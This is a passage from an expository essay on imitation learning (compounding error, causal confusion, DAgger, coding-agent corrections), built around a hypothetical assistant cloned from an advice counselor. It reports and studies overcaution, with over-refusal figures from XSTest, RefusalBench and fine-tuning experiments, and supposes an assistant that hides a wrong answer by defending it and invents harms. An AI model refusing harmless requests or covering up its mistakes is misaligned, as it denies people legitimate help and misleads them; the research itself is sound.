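If $\delta$ is the probability that the clone departs from the expert during a task of $T$ steps, the expected extra cost is at most $T\delta$, even if a departure ruins every step. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, $\delta$ is at most 0.017. The clone could therefore take up to 0.34 wrong steps on average in a 20-step task and 1.7 in a 100-step task, so the limit grows in proportion to the task's length. If the task can only succeed or fail as a whole, and failure costs 1, the limit is $\delta$ whatever the length.

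This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound holds for any given $\varepsilon$. A longer demonstration contains more decisions on which a faulty policy can differ from the expert's, so for the same number of demonstrations, the policies that match them all tend to have a lower error rate per step. But the result depends on the learner using the same policy at every step. With a separate policy for each step, there would be $M^T$ combinations to choose from, the logarithm would grow in proportion to $T$, and the limit on the extra cost would be quadratic again. The result also depends on the expert's policy being among the candidates. Otherwise, training might find no policy that agreed with the whole record, and the argument would not apply.

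Foster, Block and Misra also proved that letting the learner consult the expert during training does not improve on this result in general without further assumptions. They tested the prediction by cloning experts in two environments, one of them an Atari game, at different horizons. The gap between the clone and the expert did not grow with the horizon, and it shrank slightly in the Atari game. These experiments count against the idea that cloning must get worse as tasks get longer. They are weaker evidence about cloning a human expert, because the expert in such tests is usually a trained network, which another network can presumably represent.

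The counselor's assistant faces a further difficulty because the guarantee covers only tasks like the demonstrated ones, with the same horizon. The counselor's collection consists of single replies, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant trained on it and then used in conversations of 100 turns. A developer could address this by collecting long conversations in which she takes part. The theory suggests that whole conversations of this kind would be much more useful than the same number of opening answers.

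### Actions that are always slightly off

Robots face a harder version of the problem. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can match the counselor's choice exactly. A steering angle is continuous, so a clone will nearly always be slightly off. Counting departures from the expert is useless if every action is a departure. What matters is whether the small discrepancies die out or grow. If a discrepancy of 0.001 grew by a tenth at every step, it would still be below 0.007 after 20 steps but would reach almost 14 after 100.

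Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this kind of exponential growth can occur even in systems where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially fast, and where the expert's actions are determined by the situation and vary smoothly with it. In some such systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic clone in use grows exponentially with the horizon, relative to the error that training could achieve on the expert's data. Adding a fixed kind of random noise to the clone's actions doesn't prevent this, and neither does a more sophisticated training method that still learns only from the expert's records.

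The proof uses two systems that both fit the records, each with its own expert, where the way the expert stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, because disturbances fade by themselves, but it would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that imitates well has to act, and in one of the systems its actions amplify its own errors. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both produced larger errors at first than the policies learned from demonstrations, but ended up with smaller errors than all of them.

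This error growth can sometimes be avoided. In the same simulation, policies that commit to several actions at a time did better, as did policies that choose at random in a way that depends on the situation. Plain cloning also works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible situations. But if disturbances can grow by themselves, any method that never interacts with the system or the expert will have exponential error in the worst case.

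Simchowitz and colleagues contrast their exponential result with the cloning of discrete tokens, such as text, where errors compound at most polynomially in the horizon, as the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ already implies. Their result is therefore not a reason to distrust an assistant that only writes, but it does show that copying can be unsafe even in a stable environment. Even if the man's family were forgiving and the sale slow, so that most bad advice did little harm, a policy that reacted slightly wrongly to its own earlier advice could still make things worse with every turn.

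### Language models that read their own mistakes

In the simplest account, a language model succeeds at each step with the same probability $p$ and never corrects an error, so it completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The longest task that a model completes half the time has $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that barely shows on a single-step test therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

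Their experiments show that $p$ does not stay constant. The task required no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of a set of common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

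To test whether the decline came only from the length of the text, Sinha and colleagues wrote the models' earlier answers themselves and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so length does matter. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so this further drop meant that the models had become worse at adding. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse after one with errors.

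A likely reason is that these models have learned to continue text plausibly, and a page of sums with many mistakes probably comes from someone who will make more. To illustrate how strong this effect could be for honesty, suppose that 90% of advisers in a model's training text are candid and shade 1% of their answers, while 10% are evasive and shade half of them. A good predictor would give the first answer about a 6% chance of being shaded. After one shaded answer, the adviser is probably evasive, so the predicted chance for the next answer rises to 43%. This inference is sound unless the model wrote the earlier answer itself, so making the model a better predictor would not remove the problem. That would fit the finding that increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

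Reasoning before answering did prevent this problem, at least in this task. Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than merely continue the text, or that it may help that they can no longer see their earlier reasoning. The reasoning traces did not refer back to previous answers, so the models seem to have avoided the influence of their mistakes by ignoring them, which falls short of the recovery we want from an adviser. The score measures only whether the latest addition is correct, so a model could get full marks even if the total stayed wrong to the end.

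Other remedies helped less or would not suit a conversation. Telling the models to check their previous total at each turn gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the available context and partly because the models made errors in them. Removing all but the latest turns from the context improved accuracy, but an assistant that can no longer see that it played down the flooding cannot correct what it said.

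It is unclear how much of this applies to moral advice. The task is arithmetic, and the tested models had gone through several stages of training, so the experiment can't show that demonstrations caused the effect. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures on three more realistic tests for AI agents. They estimate that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective, and they present their results as observations about current models that further training might change. The finding still weakens any forecast, pessimistic or optimistic, that assumes the error rate stays the same at each step.

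### Whether the assumptions fit ethical conduct

The favorable result for cloning holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy, an assumption Bagnell calls "generally far too strict" for machine learning at large. A big language model can probably represent one counselor's way of answering letters, since it can write in the manner of thousands of authors. A more serious problem is that the counselor may have known things the letters don't show. If she telephoned some of her correspondents before replying, her advice depended on facts that no letter contains, and no policy based only on the letters can match her. The same is true if her views on disclosure changed over thirty years and the letters carry no dates. A record of good moral judgment is especially likely to have such gaps, because a wise adviser draws on what she has learned about the people involved.

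Moral slips are usually easy to repair within a conversation. If the counselor took over after the assistant had played down the flooding, she could correct it in one sentence, so in the terms of Ross and colleagues the cost $u$ of a slip is small. The assistant may still fail to write that sentence because it has seen no corrections in her letters, though suitable examples might fix this. Once someone has acted on the advice, even the counselor can do little. If the sister has signed the contract, or the woman has told her brother-in-law what she thinks of his portrait, no later reply restores the situation.

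Errors in these irreversible cases do not always compound. If the assistant gives one disastrous piece of advice and then behaves perfectly, the harm is permanent but happens only once. If each slip does a fixed amount of harm $h$, the expected total is at most $hT\varepsilon$, which grows linearly with the length of the task, however large $h$ is. Quadratic growth requires each later step to add harm of its own, as it does when the assistant defends its first answer with further ones. Of the two failures, the quadratic bound describes the cover-up, which is also the one a policy could avoid with almost no harm to anyone, by admitting the mistake while the sister still has time to withdraw her offer.

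## How a cloned policy learns the wrong cue

Compounding explains how a cloned policy's errors grow, but not why the policy makes particular errors. One cause is that a policy can predict the expert's actions from something that didn't influence the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. In it, two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings, but only the first network's input includes the dashboard. Both predict the driver's actions well in training, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake only when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the light is off because nobody has braked, so the car keeps going.

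The brake light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking once every 50 decisions. A policy that repeats the last action matches her actions 98% of the time, but if it starts by accelerating, it never brakes. Testing on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because a human was braking in those too. A program could safely use the light if it only had to predict a driver's next action, but once it is driving, the light only shows what the program itself has just done.

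Extra information can make a clone worse by giving the network another way to lower its loss. When the dashboard is covered, the network can do so only by using its view of the road.

### Tests with the previous action in view

De Haan and colleagues looked for the effect in five standard tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of each task, the clone could see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a small digit drawn on the game screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

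All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Those that could not see the previous action came closer to the expert's score with more demonstrations. Those that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that could see the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the clone that could not, but it played worse.

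The researchers planted this cue themselves, so these tests show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. For a more natural case, they cite Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V. Giving a policy the car's own recent path improved its predictions on held-out data (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, lower is better), so a developer choosing by validation loss would have picked that policy. But when driving, it covered about half the distance of the policy without the recent path and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

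### Finding the cause by experiment

If the state consists of $n$ separate variables, each of them either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are $2^n$ hypotheses about what the expert responds to. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the state, and $G$ is a list of zeros and ones that selects which state variables the network receives. $G$ changes at random during training, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any selection of variables. The next step is to find the right selection.

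In MountainCar, the demonstrations alone could not show which variables caused the expert's actions. The previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, while the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71. The usual statistical test checks whether a variable still adds information once the previous state and action are known. All three variables added almost nothing, so the test would have ruled out the real causes too.

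De Haan and colleagues therefore intervene in one of two ways. Their system can run policies that use different selections of variables, and use the total reward of each run to estimate which variables to keep. Alternatively, it can find the situations in which the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. For example, if a pedestrian is in front of the car and the dashboard light is off, the driver's answer would be strong evidence against the policy that relies on the light.

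Running the policies recovered most of the lost reward in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes and identified the correct variables. Asking the expert closed only part of the gap but took few questions. With the same number of questions, it did better than DAgger, which retrains the learner on the expert's answers in situations the learner itself reached. DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards.

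The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it only has to choose among selections of variables that somebody has already separated. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables together, the reward after 20 questions fell from −140 to −165. In the Atari games, where a second network first had to break the image into variables, asking the expert did not help, although running the policies did. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot system whose encoded image has 153,600 dimensions, far too many to try every selection. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where a human expert was looking as a clue to which parts of the image influenced the expert's decisions.

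### Guilt and harm in the counselor's letters

The counselor's assistant could go wrong in the same way without any dashboard. Suppose 500 of her 1,000 letters involve harm, and she advises disclosure in those 500. People who are hiding something harmful tend to feel bad about it, and the presence or absence of expressed guilt matches the presence or absence of harm in 95% of the letters. Guilt is easy to recognize, and the learner always identifies it correctly. Harm is harder to judge, since it depends on things like what a flooded cellar costs, and the learner gets it right 90% of the time. Its errors about harm are independent of whether guilt and harm match.

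A learner that follows guilt will match the counselor's verdict in 95% of the letters, and one that follows its own reading of harm in 90%. Could it do better by using both? The only letters that matter for this are those where the two cues conflict. Take a writer who sounds guilty about something that looks harmless to the learner. The probability that there is harm after all is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.68$$

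The learner should therefore base its verdict on guilt, and by symmetry the same holds when harm seems present and guilt is absent. Its reading of harm affects only its confidence. The table gives the expected numbers, first for her letters and then for 1,000 letters from people whose guilt agrees with harm only half the time.

| | Letters | Guilt gives her verdict | Reading of harm gives her verdict |
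|---|---|---|---|
| Her letters, cues agree | 860 | 855 | 855 |
| Her letters, cues conflict | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| **Her letters, total** | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |
| New letters, cues agree | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| New letters, cues conflict | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| **New letters, total** | 1,000 | 500 | 900 |

On the new letters, the assistant does no better than chance. It tells a cheerful man to say nothing about the floods, and it tells the woman who feels awful about the portrait to confess.

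More letters of the same kind would not help. In 100,000 of them, the guilt rule would be right in 9,500 of the conflicts and the harm rule in 4,500, the same proportions as before. More data would only make the learner more likely to choose the guilt rule. With 20 letters, there is about a 17% chance that the harm rule would be right more often by luck, while with 1,000 the chance is below one in 10,000.

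If the developer added 56 letters of a different kind, in which guilt suggests the wrong answer, guilt would be right in 950 of 1,056 letters, just under 90%, and the harm rule would become the better one. But the developer would have to suspect that guilt is the misleading cue to write those letters. If the misleading cue were the length of the letter, the same 56 letters might not help.

*Claude's Constitution* raises the concern that narrow training could affect a model's character more broadly, and *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Whoever compiles the training examples introduces both the feature the model should learn and others that accompany it, and the fine-tuned model cannot tell them apart. The resulting change in behavior also extends to topics the examples didn't cover. An assistant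 trained on the counselor's letters might start responding to guilt when someone asks it about a tax return. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily avoid this problem, since *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents trained that way can also come to use a tool because of a cue unrelated to whether they need it.

### Harmless requests that sound alarming

The best-documented case in chat models is probably over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it contains alarming words. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests have a distinctive vocabulary.

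*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with an explicitly safe setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. When asked about good ways of killing time at the airport, it declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested some ways to pass the time. It had evidently interpreted the question correctly, but the word "killing" still triggered a refusal. Röttger and colleagues attribute such behavior to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. Training can't be the whole explanation, because full refusals fell to 14% when they removed Meta's standing instructions to the model.

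A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used GPT-4o to remove the harm from a training set's harmful requests while keeping everything else. A request for help with stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 that seldom refuses anything declined 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on the harmful originals paired with refusals, it declined all of the cleaned-up ones. It had learned to refuse requests about filing cabinets as well as requests about theft.

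The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general requests with a matched set of 248 made from the cleaned-up requests. The model refused 96% of grade-school math problems after training with the general set and 1% with the matched set. As with the counselor's letters, a few examples that separated the cues helped more than many that didn't. The method also doesn't require guessing which cue is misleading, because a request that keeps everything except the harm breaks every such association at once. The repair was only partial. On a set of especially difficult harmless requests, the model refused 59% after the matched training, compared with 17% before any refusal training. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miscount borderline replies.

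Current models do much better on the older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes these tests as close to saturated. Newer, harder tests still produce refusals. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the Qwen 3.5 models answered only 78 to 84% of harmless borderline questions, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Models needlessly refused questions about hate and discrimination most often, 16% of the time on average, compared with 3% for questions about illegal activities. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in cybersecurity-related coding tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

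The highest refusal rates are in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 92% of trials on harmless research prompts and Sonnet 4.6 in 42%, although the test had only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that on MedQA, a set of medical questions, 215 of Fable 5's 258 misses were on questions that three other models all answered correctly. On the questions it did answer, Fable 5 was at least as accurate as the others.

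Not all of these figures reflect what a model learned from demonstrations. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Yet in the study of door-in-the-face requests, a separate filter stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts before Opus 5 saw them, including 517 labeled harmless. That was about half of all the refusals a user would have met. Some caution may also be deliberate. If one biology request in 10,000 could contribute to a weapon, a developer might accept many needless refusals, and the model would then be following the intended policy. Xue and colleagues avoided both problems by controlling the training themselves, so their experiment is the stronger evidence that demonstrations of refusal can teach the wrong cue.

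### Whether the problem is causal at all

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that clones come to rely on their own past actions, but reject de Haan and colleagues' causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading association between what the driver sees and what she does. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner could fully observe this supposed confounder in the tests, so cloning would recover the expert's policy given enough data covering every combination of circumstances and a model that can represent that policy. They conclude that the clones failed because they had too little data or too limited a model.

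On this view, apparent causal confusion is covariate shift made worse by feedback. The policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only 2% of the time, but all of its errors come when she switches actions, and each one puts the wrong action into its next input. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and they report reasonable results with stronger optimization and different kinds of model. In their own tests with 25 demonstrations, a plain clone scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and it slightly outscored the expert on another simulated robot. They take this as a sign that the usual benchmarks are too easy, since cloned policies do suffer from feedback in real driving.

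The disagreement matters because it changes what a developer should try first. If the problem is limited data or a limited model, a larger model, better optimization or more varied demonstrations may fix it without a search for causes. Spencer and colleagues also propose running the learner in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to the expert's demonstrations in those situations. The car would then learn more from the moments when the driver began to brake. This method requires a simulator, and the expert must have visited such situations at least occasionally. For the counselor, the simulator would have to imitate her correspondents convincingly.

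Feedback cannot explain the failure in the single letters, because the writer felt guilty before the assistant said anything. But the other part of the criticism applies, because the guilt rule fits the letters better than the harm rule only because the learner misreads harm in one letter out of ten. If it misread fewer than one in twenty, the harm rule would fit the original letters better, so a model that understands people better might need no repair. But if guilt and harm had agreed in every letter, neither more letters nor better reading would have favored the harm rule. In a conversation, feedback could make the problem worse. If the assistant urges the woman to confess about the portrait, she may feel guiltier, and saying so would strengthen the cue for disclosure.

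### When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

Spencer and colleagues concede that a cause hidden from the learner would leave it performing poorly even with unlimited data. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a simple game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on many records of this game, which leave out what the expert knew, learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

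As a prediction about the expert, this is perfect. If she opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. But when the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then applies the same inference to its own choice, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which says nothing about what was already in the boxes:

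$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{expert opens 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{open 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The delusion can survive contrary evidence. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the imitating model plays machine 3 and loses, it should divide by three the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other. If this is its first play, losing raises the probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best from 20% to 33%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays in which the model made this mistake. In one run it played a poor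 machine 19 times and won five times, and in another it also played mostly a poor machine. In three runs in which it treated its choices as interventions, it was playing mainly the best machine by the end.

The assistant that slants one answer and then predicts more slanted answers commits the same fallacy, because it treats its own sentence as evidence about the author. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text shows what the expert knew. If a letter describes the flooding in full, for example, the model has little left to guess about the expert's knowledge.

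Now suppose that 200 of the counselor's letters do not reveal whether anyone will be harmed, and that she phoned each of these writers before replying. In half the cases she learned of some harm and firmly advised disclosure, and in the other half she firmly advised silence. An assistant trained on these replies learns to give firm advice to writers like these, and the advice is wrong half the time. It also learns to follow "tell her" with a description of the harm, because the counselor described what she had heard on the phone. When the assistant writes "tell her" by chance, it then makes up a harm, which may be worse than the wrong advice.

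The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes this argument about language models in general. When an expert knows more than the model, she asks fewer questions than the model should, and the model learns to ask as rarely as she does. It then in effect guesses the missing facts and acts as if it had observed them. The essay attributes some of GPT-2's and GPT-3's false statements to this. Reinforcement learning discourages this because overconfidence reduces the reward, but it depends on a reward that captures what the developer wants.

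Experiments on factual questions offer some support. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied how many of the training answers contained facts the model had not already learned. The model learned these examples slowly, and its tendency to produce false answers rose in proportion as it did. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise found that overconfident wrong answers appeared at the same time as new knowledge. Neither experiment concerned advice, but both suggest that training a model to give answers it has no basis for can make it less reliable elsewhere.

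The counselor could avoid much of this by replying from the letters alone, and some of her replies would then be questions. If she keeps telephoning, she has to tell the assistant either what she heard or what she would say next after its own replies. According to Ortega and colleagues, fixed demonstrations cannot in general supply this second kind of guidance, and how to learn without it was an open problem when they wrote. They note that DAgger also asks the expert about situations the learner has reached, but for a different purpose. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the error caused by hidden knowledge remains no matter how good the model is or how many demonstrations it has seen.

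## Correcting the learner in situations of its own making

Aristotle thought lyre players needed a teacher, but a teacher who only performed would be of limited use. A pupil who loses her place mid-piece needs to know how to get back in, and a faultless performance doesn't show her how. Many researchers think machine learners have a similar need, and that a policy becomes competent by acting for itself while an expert corrects what it does. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into DAgger, on which much later work is based.

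### Acting, asking and retraining

DAgger repeats cloning over several rounds, and the learner gradually takes over the job of producing the situations in the data:

1. Start with an empty data set and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, let a mixture of expert and learner perform the task. At each step the expert's policy $\pi^*$ chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner's current policy $\hat\pi_i$ chooses it otherwise: $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$.
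3. Record every state that the mixture reaches.
4. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, including the ones where the learner acted.
5. Add the answers to those from all earlier rounds, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The mixing parameter $\beta_i$ usually starts at 1, which makes the first round ordinary cloning. A developer can then set it to 0 at once or reduce it gradually, for example by halving it each round. Leaving the expert partly in control stops a poor early policy from filling the data with situations a better one would never reach. But the average of $\beta_i$ over the rounds must approach zero so that the data come to reflect what the learner does alone.

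To prove a guarantee, Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a problem in online learning, where a learner commits to a policy, finds out its loss, and chooses again. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the rate at which policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in the states of round $i$. A method has *no regret* if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)\;\le\;\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0$$

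Retraining on everything collected so far has this property if the loss is bounded and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Once the expert has stopped acting, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the policy's error rate in the situations it creates itself, a rate that cloning does not control. If this rate averages 2% over 20 rounds, at least one of the 20 policies has a rate of 2% or less.

Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and let $u$ again be the most that a slip can cost if the expert then takes over. If the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, one of the learner's policies satisfies

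$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the horizon. The extra cost therefore grows linearly with $T$ for a given $u$, whereas the general bound for cloning is quadratic.

The result depends on several conditions. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. If no available policy can match the expert across all the situations reached, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high however many rounds there are. Neural networks don't generally have bowl-shaped losses, so for language models the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee the result. Foster, Block and Misra's reply, that consulting the expert brings no general advantage without further assumptions, still applies.

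### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, where the kart can fall off a track that floats in space. As in Bagnell's example, cloning more of a person's laps did not help, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 data points. The controller hardly ever fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. A controller trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from every round, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

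In Super Mario Bros., a character has to run through a stage without falling into gaps or touching enemies. The expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move exactly. Cloned controllers often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger added such situations to the data, and the controller learned to free Mario. He covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in an average stage. Halving the expert's share of control each round did slightly better than removing the expert after the first round (3,030 against 2,980), possibly because the expert sometimes freed Mario, letting him reach new places. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from the planner's access to the game's internal state, which the learner lacked.

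The gain was much smaller in a task closer to writing. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. It got 82% of letters right without this clue, 83.6% when it had trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The previous guess was only a small part of the program's input, so a mistake had little effect on the next input. DAgger should help most when earlier actions strongly affect what the learner faces next, as in a long conversation.

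### Two rounds with the counselor

Suppose the assistant has already trained on the counselor's 1,000 letters and now drafts replies to 200 new correspondents, at 15 sentences each. The counselor reads each draft one sentence at a time and writes what she would have put next. That gives 3,000 corrections. (Correcting every token would take some 60,000 decisions, which is one reason to work in larger units.)

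Most of the counselor's sentences are unremarkable because most of the drafts are sound. But 40 drafts open with the wrong verdict. In one, the assistant urges the woman with the portrait to confess tonight. The counselor's next sentence retracts that advice, since a kind silence about a painting hurts nobody. The assistant doesn't see this correction until it retrains, so its draft goes on to suggest what the woman should say to her brother-in-law, and the counselor writes another retraction. The counselor writes 560 retractions across the 40 bad drafts, whereas her original letters contained none.

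After retraining, the assistant gives fewer bad verdicts and withdraws some of those that remain. But nearly a fifth of the new examples were retractions, and it now sometimes withdraws good advice too. For example, it tells the man to warn his sister about the flooding, then suggests that he may prefer to say nothing. In the second round, the counselor responds to these drafts by standing by the good advice. The next training run includes both the first round's retractions and the second round's firm replies. To fit both, the assistant has to tell good verdicts from bad ones or find some cue that separates them in these drafts. If it trained only on the latest corrections, it might go back to defending everything it had said.

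Correction of this kind does not fix every fault. If the assistant relies on guilt instead of harm, and the two go together as reliably in the new letters as in the old, correcting more drafts will do little to change that. DAgger adds situations that the learner causes, but a developer still has to look for letters with guilt but no harm, or harm but no guilt, when correspondents happen not to send them.

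### Corrections for coding agents

Software engineering is a convenient place to try these methods on language models because an agent may take dozens of turns to find and fix a bug, and automatic tests can then check the repair. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student model begin a task and a stronger expert model take over at a random turn, up to the thirtieth, and finish it. They kept only runs whose repair passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. In one example, the student spends 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert finds and fixes it.

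Unlike in DAgger, the expert acts on its own suggestions. DAgger records what the expert would do next but doesn't carry it out, so no test can check whether it would have worked. But this change loses DAgger's no-regret guarantee. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Lauffer and colleagues report relative gains over cloning of 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, and Epoch AI now rates it as flawed. Its scores are therefore poor measures of absolute ability, but they can still help compare methods within one study.

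The experiments also support the diagnosis behind the method. Lauffer and colleagues turned the histories of student and expert runs into numerical representations and measured the distance between them. The distance rose sharply between about the tenth and thirtieth turns and kept growing, even though the students had trained on the expert's runs. This analysis covered only 10 problems. Complete expert runs were still useful for training, since an equal mix of them and corrected runs worked better than either alone.

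The 32B student barely improved when it trained on its own turns in the corrected runs as well as the expert's. It solved 31.8% of the problems, up from 31.2%, compared with 40.0% when it trained only on the expert's turns. Passing the tests was also not enough to make a run good training data. Some successful runs contained long loops in which the agent kept reading files, and training on them lowered the student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%. An adviser could learn a bad habit in the same way if a correspondent's problem worked out despite the advice.

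*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. Whoever acts, the teacher also supplies the turn that the student should learn. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that each student solved.

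| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger's leads over on-policy distillation, 3.9 and 3.6 points, come to about 18 and 17 problems out of 466. On a separate set of 100 problems, the leads were only 1 and 3 problems. The measurements taken during training are more informative. On the student's own text, a cloned student's predictions first moved closer to the teacher's and then drifted away as cloning continued, while the DAgger student's predictions stayed close. One would expect this if fixed demonstrations gradually stop covering the situations the student reaches.

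### Scoring the student's words

In on-policy distillation the student also writes its own text, but the teacher only scores it. The score of a token $y_t$ compares the probabilities that teacher and student give it in state $s_t$:

$$A_t=\log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

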